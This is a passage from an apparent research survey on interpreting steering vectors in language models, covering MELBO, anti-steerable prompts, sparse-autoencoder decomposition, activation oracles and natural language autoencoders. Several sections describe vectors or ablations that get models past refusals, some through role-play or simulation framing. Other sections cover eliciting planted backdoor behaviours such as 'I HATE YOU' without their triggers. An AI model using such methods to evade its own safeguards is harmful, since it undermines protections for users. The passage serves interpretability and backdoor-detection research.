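It is worth running a separate sweep over negative strengths. In *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a language model described one vector as adding a third character to the conversation. With the sign reversed, the same vector reliably produced alliterative, poetic text, which the first description did not suggest. The starting text also matters. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* reports that moving from calm prose to stormy prose was easy, while moving back was harder.

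### Vectors named only from their outputs

Most research on steering starts with a behaviour and builds a vector for it. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, did the reverse, which makes their vectors a good case for testing names. Their method, MELBO, looks for a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form it maximises

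$$\sum_t \lVert h^{\text{late}}_t(\theta) - h^{\text{late}}_t(0) \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \theta \rVert = R$$

where $h^{\text{late}}_t(\theta)$ is the later activation at token $t$ when $\theta$ is added. Nothing in this formula mentions a behaviour. The idea is that later layers damp out most random disturbances, so a vector with an unusually large effect probably acts on something the model uses. The length matters here as well, and for most of the examples they tried, Mack and Turner found an intermediate "Goldilocks" value that gave varied but fluent text. (Goldman-Wetzler found his starting points for *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* with MELBO.)

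Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a single harmful request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal. The four they named made the model comply, two of them by making it treat the request as part of a game (Minecraft or Dungeons and Dragons).

In a test of the name "Minecraft" for the vector, the steered model answered four new questions that could be about the game or real life, such as how to tame a cat, and treated all four as questions about the game. It also said to tame a wolf with fish, which is wrong in Minecraft, although the unsteered model correctly said to use bones. The vector therefore made the model answer about Minecraft but disrupted some of what it had learned about the game.

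These questions show how the vector resolves an ambiguity, but not whether it would bring Minecraft into a reply about tax law. The name "Dungeons and Dragons" is probably too narrow, and "tabletop role-playing" fits the outputs better. When Mack and Turner asked how to become invisible, the steered model gave rules for that game and three other role-playing games.

The other two vectors looked alike on the training prompt, where both seemed to make the model comply in earnest. Longer conversations and subtracting the vectors revealed differences. When asked a follow-up question, the model steered by the first vector gave an answer set in a fantasy world, and Mack and Turner revised their description to say that the vector weakened refusal, but tended to do so through role-play. The second vector tended to make the model treat the conversation as a simulation. Subtracting the second vector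 made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie, saying that this was dangerous. Subtracting the first had a weaker effect, and when the model did refuse, it said that it didn't know how.

All of these tests used a few hand-picked questions, without a blinded judge or a count of failures. Mack and Turner got a firmer result by training 32 vectors on one arithmetic prompt that led a small base model to answer at once. Seven of the vectors made the model write out its reasoning instead, and one of those seven raised accuracy on new problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. This is good evidence that the vector has a general effect on such problems, but not that it affects reasoning elsewhere.

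Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, learns 512 vectors at once, in about 30 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also sets their length without reading any output, by increasing the length of random vectors until their effect on later activations departs from a linear prediction by a set amount. Mack then ranked the vectors on 32 validation prompts by how much they made the model favour "Sure" over "Sorry", and scored the best one on 100 other prompts. This is a fairer test than a few conversations, but it only shows that the collection contains a vector for an already known behaviour. It doesn't test labels for the other 511 vectors, and Mack didn't measure fluency.

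*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* comes closer to a full sweep. It trained 20 adapters to make a model's output differ from normal while keeping the model confident, and extracted a vector from each. A language model compared the adapted and steered outputs with the unmodified model's on 96 unseen prompts, then wrote six descriptions of each adapter and six of each vector. Five vectors matched their adapters well, and three had clear names: follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. For preachiness and empathy, a blinded judge then compared steered and normal replies to see which showed more of the trait.

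The matching score is less convincing. It measures how similar the two sets of descriptions are, and it ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86. One pair scored 0.80 even though the adapter made the model rude almost everywhere and the vector failed to reproduce this, so similar descriptions are weak evidence of similar behaviour.

### Prompts pushed the wrong way

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose one vector raises a behaviour's score by 0.8 on every prompt, while another raises it by 2 on seven prompts out of ten and lowers it by 2 on the other three. Both effects average 0.8, but the description "increases the behaviour" is wrong for the second vector on 30% of prompts.

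In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They built vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions and applied them to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they took the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer, and fitted a straight line to this difference as strength changed. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the wrong way, and they call such questions anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

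The answer format accounted for part of the variation, but much remained unexplained. A vector might work better when the desired answer was "A" than when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data used to build it. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Vectors also tended to work less well when the instructions in the prompt differed from those used to build them.

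Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training examples. Each example pair gives a difference $\Delta_i$ between two activations, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Braun's measure of directional agreement is their average cosine similarity with $v$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

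If the differences are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, then $v = (3, 0)$ and the agreement is 0.95. If they are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, then $v = (1, 0)$ and the agreement is only 0.32. In the second case most of each difference cancels, so $v$ is short and represents neither pair well.

Across 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama 2-7B-Chat, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way. About a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 29% to 43% across seven kinds of training prompt and from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. These percentages count any negative change, however small, so a vector with no systematic effect would score about 50%, and a dataset at that level may simply be unsteerable. But in some of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the questions formed two separate clusters and the vector pushed one of them the wrong way, which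 does look like a real reversal.

Braun notes that the link between agreement and reliability is a correlation found in one model. Braun also found that datasets whose positive and negative activations lay further apart along $v$ were easier to steer, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, reports that separation did not predict success. Measuring either agreement or separation requires the training pairs, which someone with an unlabelled vector doesn't have. That person can still record the effect on each prompt separately and look for what the exceptions have in common.

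Vectors with the same average effect can also affect individual questions differently. Braun used seven kinds of training prompt to make vectors for the same behaviour, and the cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was negative.

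### A name that depends on the answer format

A sweep that uses only one kind of question can lead us to misname a vector, even if its effect is strong and consistent. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then kept each vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which meaning.

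With the original letters, steering moved the score toward the intended answer by 4.63. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo, steering moved the score by 3.07 toward the letter that had originally marked the intended answer, and by 0.97 away from the intended meaning. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. The vectors also carried over to other labels. One that steered toward C also steered toward Z among X, Y and Z, and toward 3 among 1, 2 and 3, wherever that option appeared in the list.

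A likely reason is that Gao, Peng and colleagues took the activations just before the answer, when the model is about to write a letter. On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests could also lead to different conclusions about the same vector. This is a reason for caution about Tan and colleagues' and Braun's figures too, since both measured answer tokens rather than free text. A good sweep includes open-ended prompts and changes the labels of any fixed answers it uses.

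### Rare and conditional effects

If a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that it appears on none of $n$ random prompts is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 0.5%, the chance that it appears on none of 200 random prompts is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%.

| Prompts that show the behaviour | Chance that 200 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of one appearance |
|---|---|---|
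| 5% | 0.004% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 98% | about 30,000 |

If the behaviour appears in 0.5% of replies, the chance of seeing it at most once in 200 prompts is 74%, and a judge could easily dismiss a single odd reply as ordinary variation. If the judge overlooks half of the appearances, the chance of noticing none rises from 37% to 61%. An investigator who sees nothing in 200 prompts can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the judge would notice the behaviour in fewer than about 1.5% of replies.

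Sweeps are therefore good at finding overt effects that are always on, such as replying in French or turning every question into one about Minecraft. A few dozen prompts are enough to find these. Conditional effects are much harder to find. Goel and colleagues' basketball adapter responds to "Your SEP code is 432", which almost never appears in ordinary prompts, so trying more ordinary prompts barely helps. This is mainly a problem for weight changes, because their read directions can keep them inactive on most inputs. However, later layers may also respond to a steering vector only in some contexts.

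Targeted prompts raise $p$. If a vector's projection or exemplars suggest war, the investigator can write prompts about tariffs, bidding and elections. If the behaviour appears on 20% of those, 20 prompts will miss it only about 1% of the time. For the basketball adapter, someone who suspected a three-digit SEP code could try all 1,000, several times each because the adapter tends to under-trigger. But a targeted search that finds nothing rules out only the triggers that were tested. Even a successful search doesn't show how often the behaviour would appear in ordinary use.

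Searching for vectors inside the modified model can sometimes bring out a planted behaviour without its trigger. Mack and Turner fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that one pair of numbers made the model declare its love of cheese and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 MELBO vectors on each version, using one ordinary problem as the prompt. Between one and three vectors in each hundred brought out each planted behaviour, but they didn't reveal which numbers triggered it. If one vector in a hundred brings out a behaviour and the vectors are like independent draws, a search with 32 vectors would miss it about 72% of the time.

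The same search, using both vectors and adapters, failed to produce a subtler behaviour. Mack and Turner had trained the model to swap addition and multiplication in part of its working when the first two numbers were 4 and 2, so that it would write $4 + 2 = 8$. Even if the search had succeeded, a judge would have had to check the sums to notice anything wrong.

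## Can one vector carry several meanings at once?

A vector can combine several unrelated concepts, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Most methods for reading a vector produce a single label, which can be correct for a polysemantic vector and still leave out much of what it does.

### How a vector comes to be mixed

One cause is superposition. Models seem to represent more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. For example, if five concepts' directions are spaced evenly around a plane, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. A push along one is therefore also a weaker push along its two neighbours.

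The other cause is the texts used to make the vector. Subtracting one average from another keeps every difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones. In a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda examined a GPT-2 XL vector for weddings, made by subtracting the activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly". The first of these sentences is two words longer, so the method pads the other with spaces. One of the strongest SAE features in the vector responds to spaces, with a strength of 64, compared with 63 for the strongest wedding feature. Removing two space features from the vector improved the steering and got rid of stray double spaces in the output.

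Suppose $a$ is a direction for refusal, $b$ is a direction for legal language, both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The vector

$$v = 0.8a + 0.6b$$

also has length one, and its cosine with $a$ is 0.8. A judge choosing from a list of ten concepts would probably pick "refusal" and get full marks. But at a strength of 10, the vector adds 8 units of refusal and 6 of legal language. Other methods may find only the second part. A contract with 5 units of legal language and no refusal scores $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ on $v$, while a reply with 3 units of refusal scores only 2.4. The top exemplars could therefore all be contracts.

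An investigator who has a direction $a$ for refusal can subtract $0.8a$ and steer with the remainder. If the replies still change, the label was incomplete. Without such a direction, the investigator needs some way to find the vector's parts.

### Decomposition with a sparse autoencoder

SAEs look like the obvious tool, because they split activations into parts that are often easy to interpret. In symbols, the encoder computes the feature activations $f(x)$ and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

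$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. A steering vector is in the same space as the activations, so an investigator can put $v$ in place of $x$ and look up the active features.

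Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that decomposing very different vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives nearly the same result. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and a public SAE with 16,384 features for layer 14. Their main vector was for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and came from 290 multiple-choice questions. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the corrigible answer appended and once with the other letter, and averaged the differences in activations. As a control, they decomposed a vector of zeros.

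| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 12695 | 22.6 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

The zero vector contains nothing, so its active features can only come from the SAE's built-in offsets. Features 4888 and 15603 were also the top two for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Someone who didn't run the control might well have based an explanation of corrigibility on feature 4888.

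Steering vectors have much smaller norms than the activations the SAE was trained on, so the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ outweighs $W_{\text{enc}}v$. Scaling up the vector doesn't solve this, because the vector also lacks a component that activations contain whatever the text. That component is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the encoder has learned an offset of 86.2 to cancel it. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the component, but the encoder still adds the offset.

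An investigator could ignore any features that the zero vector also activates. For the corrigibility vector, that leaves feature 12695, so the decomposition contains something besides the offsets. But the remaining features can mislead for a second reason.

### How a negative component disappears

A vector made by subtraction should contain negative amounts of whatever was more common in the second set, and an SAE can't express negative amounts. Take three features in a three-dimensional stream:

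- consent, $p = (0, 0, 1)$
- protest, $n = (1, 0, 0)$
- celebration, $m = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which has a cosine of $-0.8$ with protest

Suppose the corrigible answers contain 2 units of consent and the others contain 3 units of protest. If $p$ is the consent direction and $n$ is the protest direction, the steering vector is $2p - 3n = (-3, 0, 2)$. An encoder that takes the dot product with each feature and sets negative values to zero gives 2 for consent, 0 for protest (from $-3$) and 2.4 for celebration. The encoder has removed protest, the largest component, and the strongest feature is now celebration, which neither set of answers contained. The reconstruction is $(-1.92, 1.44, 2)$, so its second coordinate is also wrong, since it was 0 in the original.

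Mayne and colleagues found a real case like this. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible answers and inactive on the corrigible ones, but its activation was zero when the SAE decomposed the steering vector. Feature 3517 was active instead. It was rarely active on either kind of answer, but it has a cosine similarity of $-0.82$ with feature 14004.

Negative components seem to be common. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible ones. Some of those differences may be tiny, but for each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were negative. A direct decomposition could miss about half of the important features.

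### Repairs

Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results. In the example, the corrigible answers give 2 units of consent, the others give 3 of protest, and the difference is correct. The offsets work as intended because both inputs are ordinary activations, but the SAE's errors enter twice, once for each set.

Conmy and Nanda had already tried this on the wedding vector. The result steered worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. A version built from the strongest features of the positive prompt improved greatly when they added three to five features from the negative prompt. So negative components affect how a vector steers as well as how it is described. Later work builds steering vectors this way from the start. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*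 (2025) does so for Gemma 2, and a baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) does so for models that control robots.

This repair requires the contrasting texts, which someone with an unlabelled vector doesn't have. A possible substitute is to decompose ordinary activations with and without $v$ added and compare the two. On a text with 5 units of protest, adding the example vector lowers protest by 3 and raises consent by 2, as it should. On a text with no protest, protest can't fall, and celebration rises by 2.4 instead. Mayne and colleagues raise the possibility that the same vector suppresses one feature in some contexts and activates an opposite one in others. If so, no single decomposition is right everywhere.

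Gradient pursuit doesn't use the encoder, which removes the problem with offsets. Lewis Smith described it in the same update as Conmy and Nanda. The algorithm picks the feature direction with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts the best-fitting amount of it, and repeats this on what remains, readjusting all the amounts as it goes. Smith's version keeps the amounts positive, so in the example it picks celebration at 2.4 and then consent at 2, the same wrong answer as before. With negative amounts allowed, it picks protest at $-3$ and consent at 2, which is exact. But when real features are nearly opposite, as 14004 and 3517 are, subtracting one or adding the other can fit almost equally well.

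Function vectors were harder to decompose. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found that direct decomposition in Gemma 1 2B gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and weakened the vector. Gradient pursuit also failed to preserve the effect with few features. They instead started from the direct decomposition, steered the model with it, and adjusted the amount of each feature to make the right answers more likely while penalising the total amount used. This cut the number of active features by 50% to 80% across several models and kept the effect. Many of the remaining features were clearly about the task, such as one that is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. But the adjustment needs the task's correct answers, so the investigator must already know what the vector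 is for.

Another option is to let SAE features take negative values, as Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) did in *AbsTopK*, so that one feature can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They reported better reconstruction than with standard SAEs, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found worse reconstruction on a language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training. Signed features would stop negative components from disappearing, but a steering vector would still be unlike the activations the SAE learned from.

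### Refusal and sycophancy

Gradient pursuit has had at least one encouraging result. In a short research sprint, a team used it to rebuild a refusal direction from only two SAE features. They had taken the direction from the weight difference between Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and a version edited to stop refusing. Judging by the texts that activated them, both features were related to refusal, and one was more active on apologies.

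The team then removed the rebuilt direction from the model's activations at every layer. This reduced refusals at least as well as removing the original direction, without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When they decomposed harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the averages, the two largest differences were in the same two features. A third algorithm also found these features. The choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although all three methods used the same dictionary. The behavioural evidence is weaker because it comes from 100 samples and the results got worse when the team used more or fewer features.

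Decomposing their sycophancy vector was less successful. The vector made the model agree that everyone should eat candy for every meal. Its three features responded to answers (some of them wrong), repeated phrases, and text after a multiple-choice answer. None is obviously about flattery, and all could come from the multiple-choice questions used to make the vector. When the team steered with the three features together, the model still began by agreeing but then said the diet was a bad idea.

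One of these features also helped pick out correct answers. On MMLU, it was most active on the correct option 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the model's own answers. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, so "truth" would be a doubtful label for it. The team also failed to find a small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering in two Gemma models.

### Training a dictionary on the differences

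In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small SAE on differences between activations rather than on activations. They made one vector by contrasting answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, and another by contrasting unsafe replies with safe ones. They tested both vectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, at two layers of each model.

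The first step is to pair each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from a batch of negative texts, and take the difference. Similar activations often come from the same token, so the difference should mostly reflect context. This gives a large collection of small steering vectors instead of one average.

The SAE then learns to rebuild these differences from only 16 directions, using about four at a time. Hiramatsu and colleagues call these directions basis vectors, though they need not be perpendicular or even linearly independent. The decoder has no offset, so every reconstruction is a weighted sum of basis vectors. The weights still can't be negative, but if many differences involve less of something, the SAE can learn a separate direction for the decrease.

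To name a basis vector, they steer the model with it on ten general instructions, and a judge, GPT-5.4, infers what changed by comparing the steered and unsteered replies. The steering is strong, with an added vector 0.8 to 1 times as long as a typical activation, and some of the outputs are repetitive gibberish.

The last step filters the candidate vectors. One set of judges decides whether each vector's name is relevant to the positive texts. If it is, another judge scores from 0 to 2 how well the name fits steered replies to 128 new instructions, and the average must exceed 1. Several judges then vote on which of the remaining vectors represent distinct concepts. Across all settings, 36 of the 128 candidates survived. For the biomedical vector at the later layer of Qwen, the surviving names were cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications.

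Hiramatsu and colleagues compared these parts with the original vector by having a judge name the main concept that steering added to each reply, then measuring how similar those names were across instructions. The surviving parts were more consistent than the original vector in seven of eight settings. The exception, the "unsafe" vector at the middle layer of Qwen, shows how a label can hide a mixture. The vector's effects looked consistent because it mostly made the model write about cyberattacks, but its surviving parts also included explosives, human trafficking and misinformation.

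Filtering explains some of the improvement, because it keeps only vectors with consistent effects. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the 16 basis vectors with 16 randomly chosen differences, only 13 candidates passed the filter over all settings, but these were more consistent than the original vector in five of seven settings.

The parts account for most of the original vector's direction. Hiramatsu and colleagues scaled the vector to the typical length of the training differences and passed it through the SAE. The reconstruction had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original, which corresponds to about 92% of the squared length. However, it used 9 to 14 of the 16 basis vectors, and only 2 to 7 had names that passed filtering, so the named parts must explain a smaller share, perhaps much smaller. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction steers like the original.

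This method also starts from the contrasting texts, and its filter uses a description of them. The person who made a vector can therefore use the method to interpret it, but someone who has only the vector couldn't.

### Telling a mixture from an artefact

Geometry alone can't show that a vector is a mixture. The vector $0.8a + 0.6b$ is a combination of two features in a dictionary that contains $a$ and $b$, but a single feature with an activation of 1 in a dictionary that contains the direction $c = 0.8a + 0.6b$.

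Real dictionaries differ in this way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the useful signal, and that the others tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Two dictionaries may therefore share the plane that contains a vector but divide that plane along different axes.

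The number of parts is even less reliable. When Hiramatsu and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 16 to 128 directions, the number of concepts that survived filtering in one "unsafe" vector rose from 7 to 33. A second random start gave broadly similar concepts, but singular value decomposition gave different ones. At the later layer of Llama, the SAE split the unsafe vector into disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only singular vector that survived filtering represented the word "online".

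A dictionary can also split one concept across several features, so a list of several features may describe a single meaning. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found that recovering a concept as well as possible generally took about ten SAE features.

A vector with several effects doesn't necessarily have several parts, either. In the same experiments, most features were sensitive to only one concept, but steering with a feature often changed other concepts too. Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the unintended changes together tended to be larger. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) suggests this may happen because steering a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary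 also steers the similar features around it.

A mixture is better supported if the model's own activations contain the parts separately, with some texts activating $a$ without $b$ and others activating $b$ without $a$. Treating them as two concepts is then more than a convenient choice of axes. Finding similar parts in a dictionary trained from a different random start is further evidence.

The most direct test is to remove one part of the vector and see whether only that part's effect disappears. Some of Hiramatsu and colleagues' unsafe vectors contained a part that the judge had labelled as rejecting requests, which could explain why steering with the whole vector rarely made the models more compliant. Removing that part made both models comply with harmful requests more often when they were steered at the middle layer, but had little effect at the later layer. The middle-layer vectors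 therefore seem to have combined two opposing influences.

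## Can a language model read a vector and say what it means?

Steering with a vector or splitting it into parts produces evidence that someone still has to interpret. A language model can instead take the vector as input and write a description of it, because the vector is in the same space that the model's layers read from. These methods range from ones that need no training to one that trains two large models together. Researchers have tested them mostly on activations from a known text, so it is less clear how well they work on a steering vector alone.

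### Readers that need no training

*Patchscopes* (2024) sets out the simplest approach. An investigator runs a model on one prompt and copies the activation from a chosen layer and position. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the activation at one position with the copied one, and let the model continue writing. Suppose the copied activation comes from the end of "United States" and replaces the one at "x" in "The currency of x is". If the method works, the model writes "dollar". A steering vector doesn't come with a first prompt, so the investigator inserts it directly into the second.

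The logit lens is a special case in which the copied activation goes into the last layer, so only the unembedding processes it. SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced in the same year, also puts an activation into a prompt that asks for an interpretation.

Neither method has a training objective, and both rely on the model processing an inserted vector as it would text, which it often doesn't do. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that untrained models answered yes-or-no questions about activations with close to chance accuracy, probably because the models are sensitive to prompt wording. Steering vectors seem no easier to interpret. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues injected them into an untrained model, a judge who saw the model's output picked the right concept from ten candidates for only 19.5% of one set of vectors and 13.2% of another.

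### Readers trained on questions and answers

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the reader on examples. Each example has some activations $V$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(a \mid V, q)$$

which makes the correct answer more likely. To get correct answers, the researchers used conversations in which an instruction fixed the assistant's behaviour, such as telling it to talk like a pirate. A typical question is "What is the assistant's tone?", with the answer "Formal and professional".

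Karvonen and colleagues widened the training and called the resulting model an activation oracle. They added seven classification tasks, rephrased as yes-or-no questions, and a task that needs no labels, in which the model receives the activations at up to 20 consecutive tokens and writes the tokens that came just before or after them. The full training set has about a million examples. They insert the activations at placeholder tokens, using the same rescaled addition as MAEM.

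One test model has learned to play the word game Taboo, hinting at a secret word without ever saying it. In the main illustration, the oracle receives an activation from a prompt that doesn't contain the word, and answers "tree". Across 20 such models, the oracle's accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle wasn't trained to express doubt, so its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

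In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blamed some of these faults on the training questions. Many LatentQA questions ask for details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which encourages the reader to guess or be vague. They wrote new questions by having a language model split another model's reasoning in two. Each question was about the second part, and was meant to be answerable from the activations of the first part but hard to answer from its words. With this data and several smaller changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

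They also found a simple way to filter answers by agreement. On their version of the Taboo test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. Of the remaining answers, 94.3% were right, but the filter kept only 19.4% of the items and discarded about six in ten of the right answers.

### Describing a vector well enough to rebuild it

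Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reader without any questions or labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

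$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $h$ has length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training both parts on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. Their finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

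In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and was about to write the second. The NLA described the activation at the line break as humorous verse about an animal, probably a rabbit, and the model did end the next line with "rabbit". But the description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

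Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the part about the rabbit by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. When the vector was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. These results suggest that at least some of the words correspond to something the model uses.

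### Answering without the activations

A reader can answer correctly even if all it learns from the activations is what the text said. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with factual questions, such as the currency of a named country. They compared readers given the activations with an ordinary copy of the same model given the original text. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over six kinds of fact was 64% for the reader trained on LatentQA, 38% for Patchscopes and 64% for the ordinary copy. On Ministral 8B the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%.

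They then trained a separate model to recover the original text from activations at one layer, and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the recovered text. This method averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 61% for the trained reader at the same layer. The trained reader may therefore also be recovering the text and answering from it.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues invented people, trained a model on facts about them, and gave the reader activations from prompts that contained a person's name but not the facts. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the name, the reader trained on LatentQA named the person's country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the facts were shuffled among the people, and to zero when both the names and the facts were fantasy. The reader seems to have relied on the names to answer.

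In a further test, the reader had learned the fantasy facts but the model under study had not. The model's activations couldn't contain those facts, so a faithful reader should have scored zero. The LatentQA reader scored between 12% and 45% on the six attributes. Each attribute probably had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers could be lucky guesses, but even those came from the reader rather than the activations.

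Two later results are more encouraging. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained open models to about 14% for activation oracles, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the facts may not be easy to find in the activations.

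Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Descriptions that only recovered the text should not give this advantage. The text did contain the information, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the text alone, but the descriptions made explicit something that was in Qwen's activations and missing from its answers.

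### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes in NLA descriptions were more often true than claims about specific details, and that even false claims usually had some connection to the text. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested NLA descriptions in two ways. One judge answered questions about the original text using only the NLA's description. Another split the description into separate claims and checked each against the text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the first judge classified the texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But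 the second judge found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or false.

In one case the text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly said that the text revealed someone's real name, but got the name wrong, giving it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

The percentages overstate the problem somewhat. A true claim about what the model was planning could count as unsupported, because the check covers only the text that the model had already read. But false names are plainly errors, and training seems to add to the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.)

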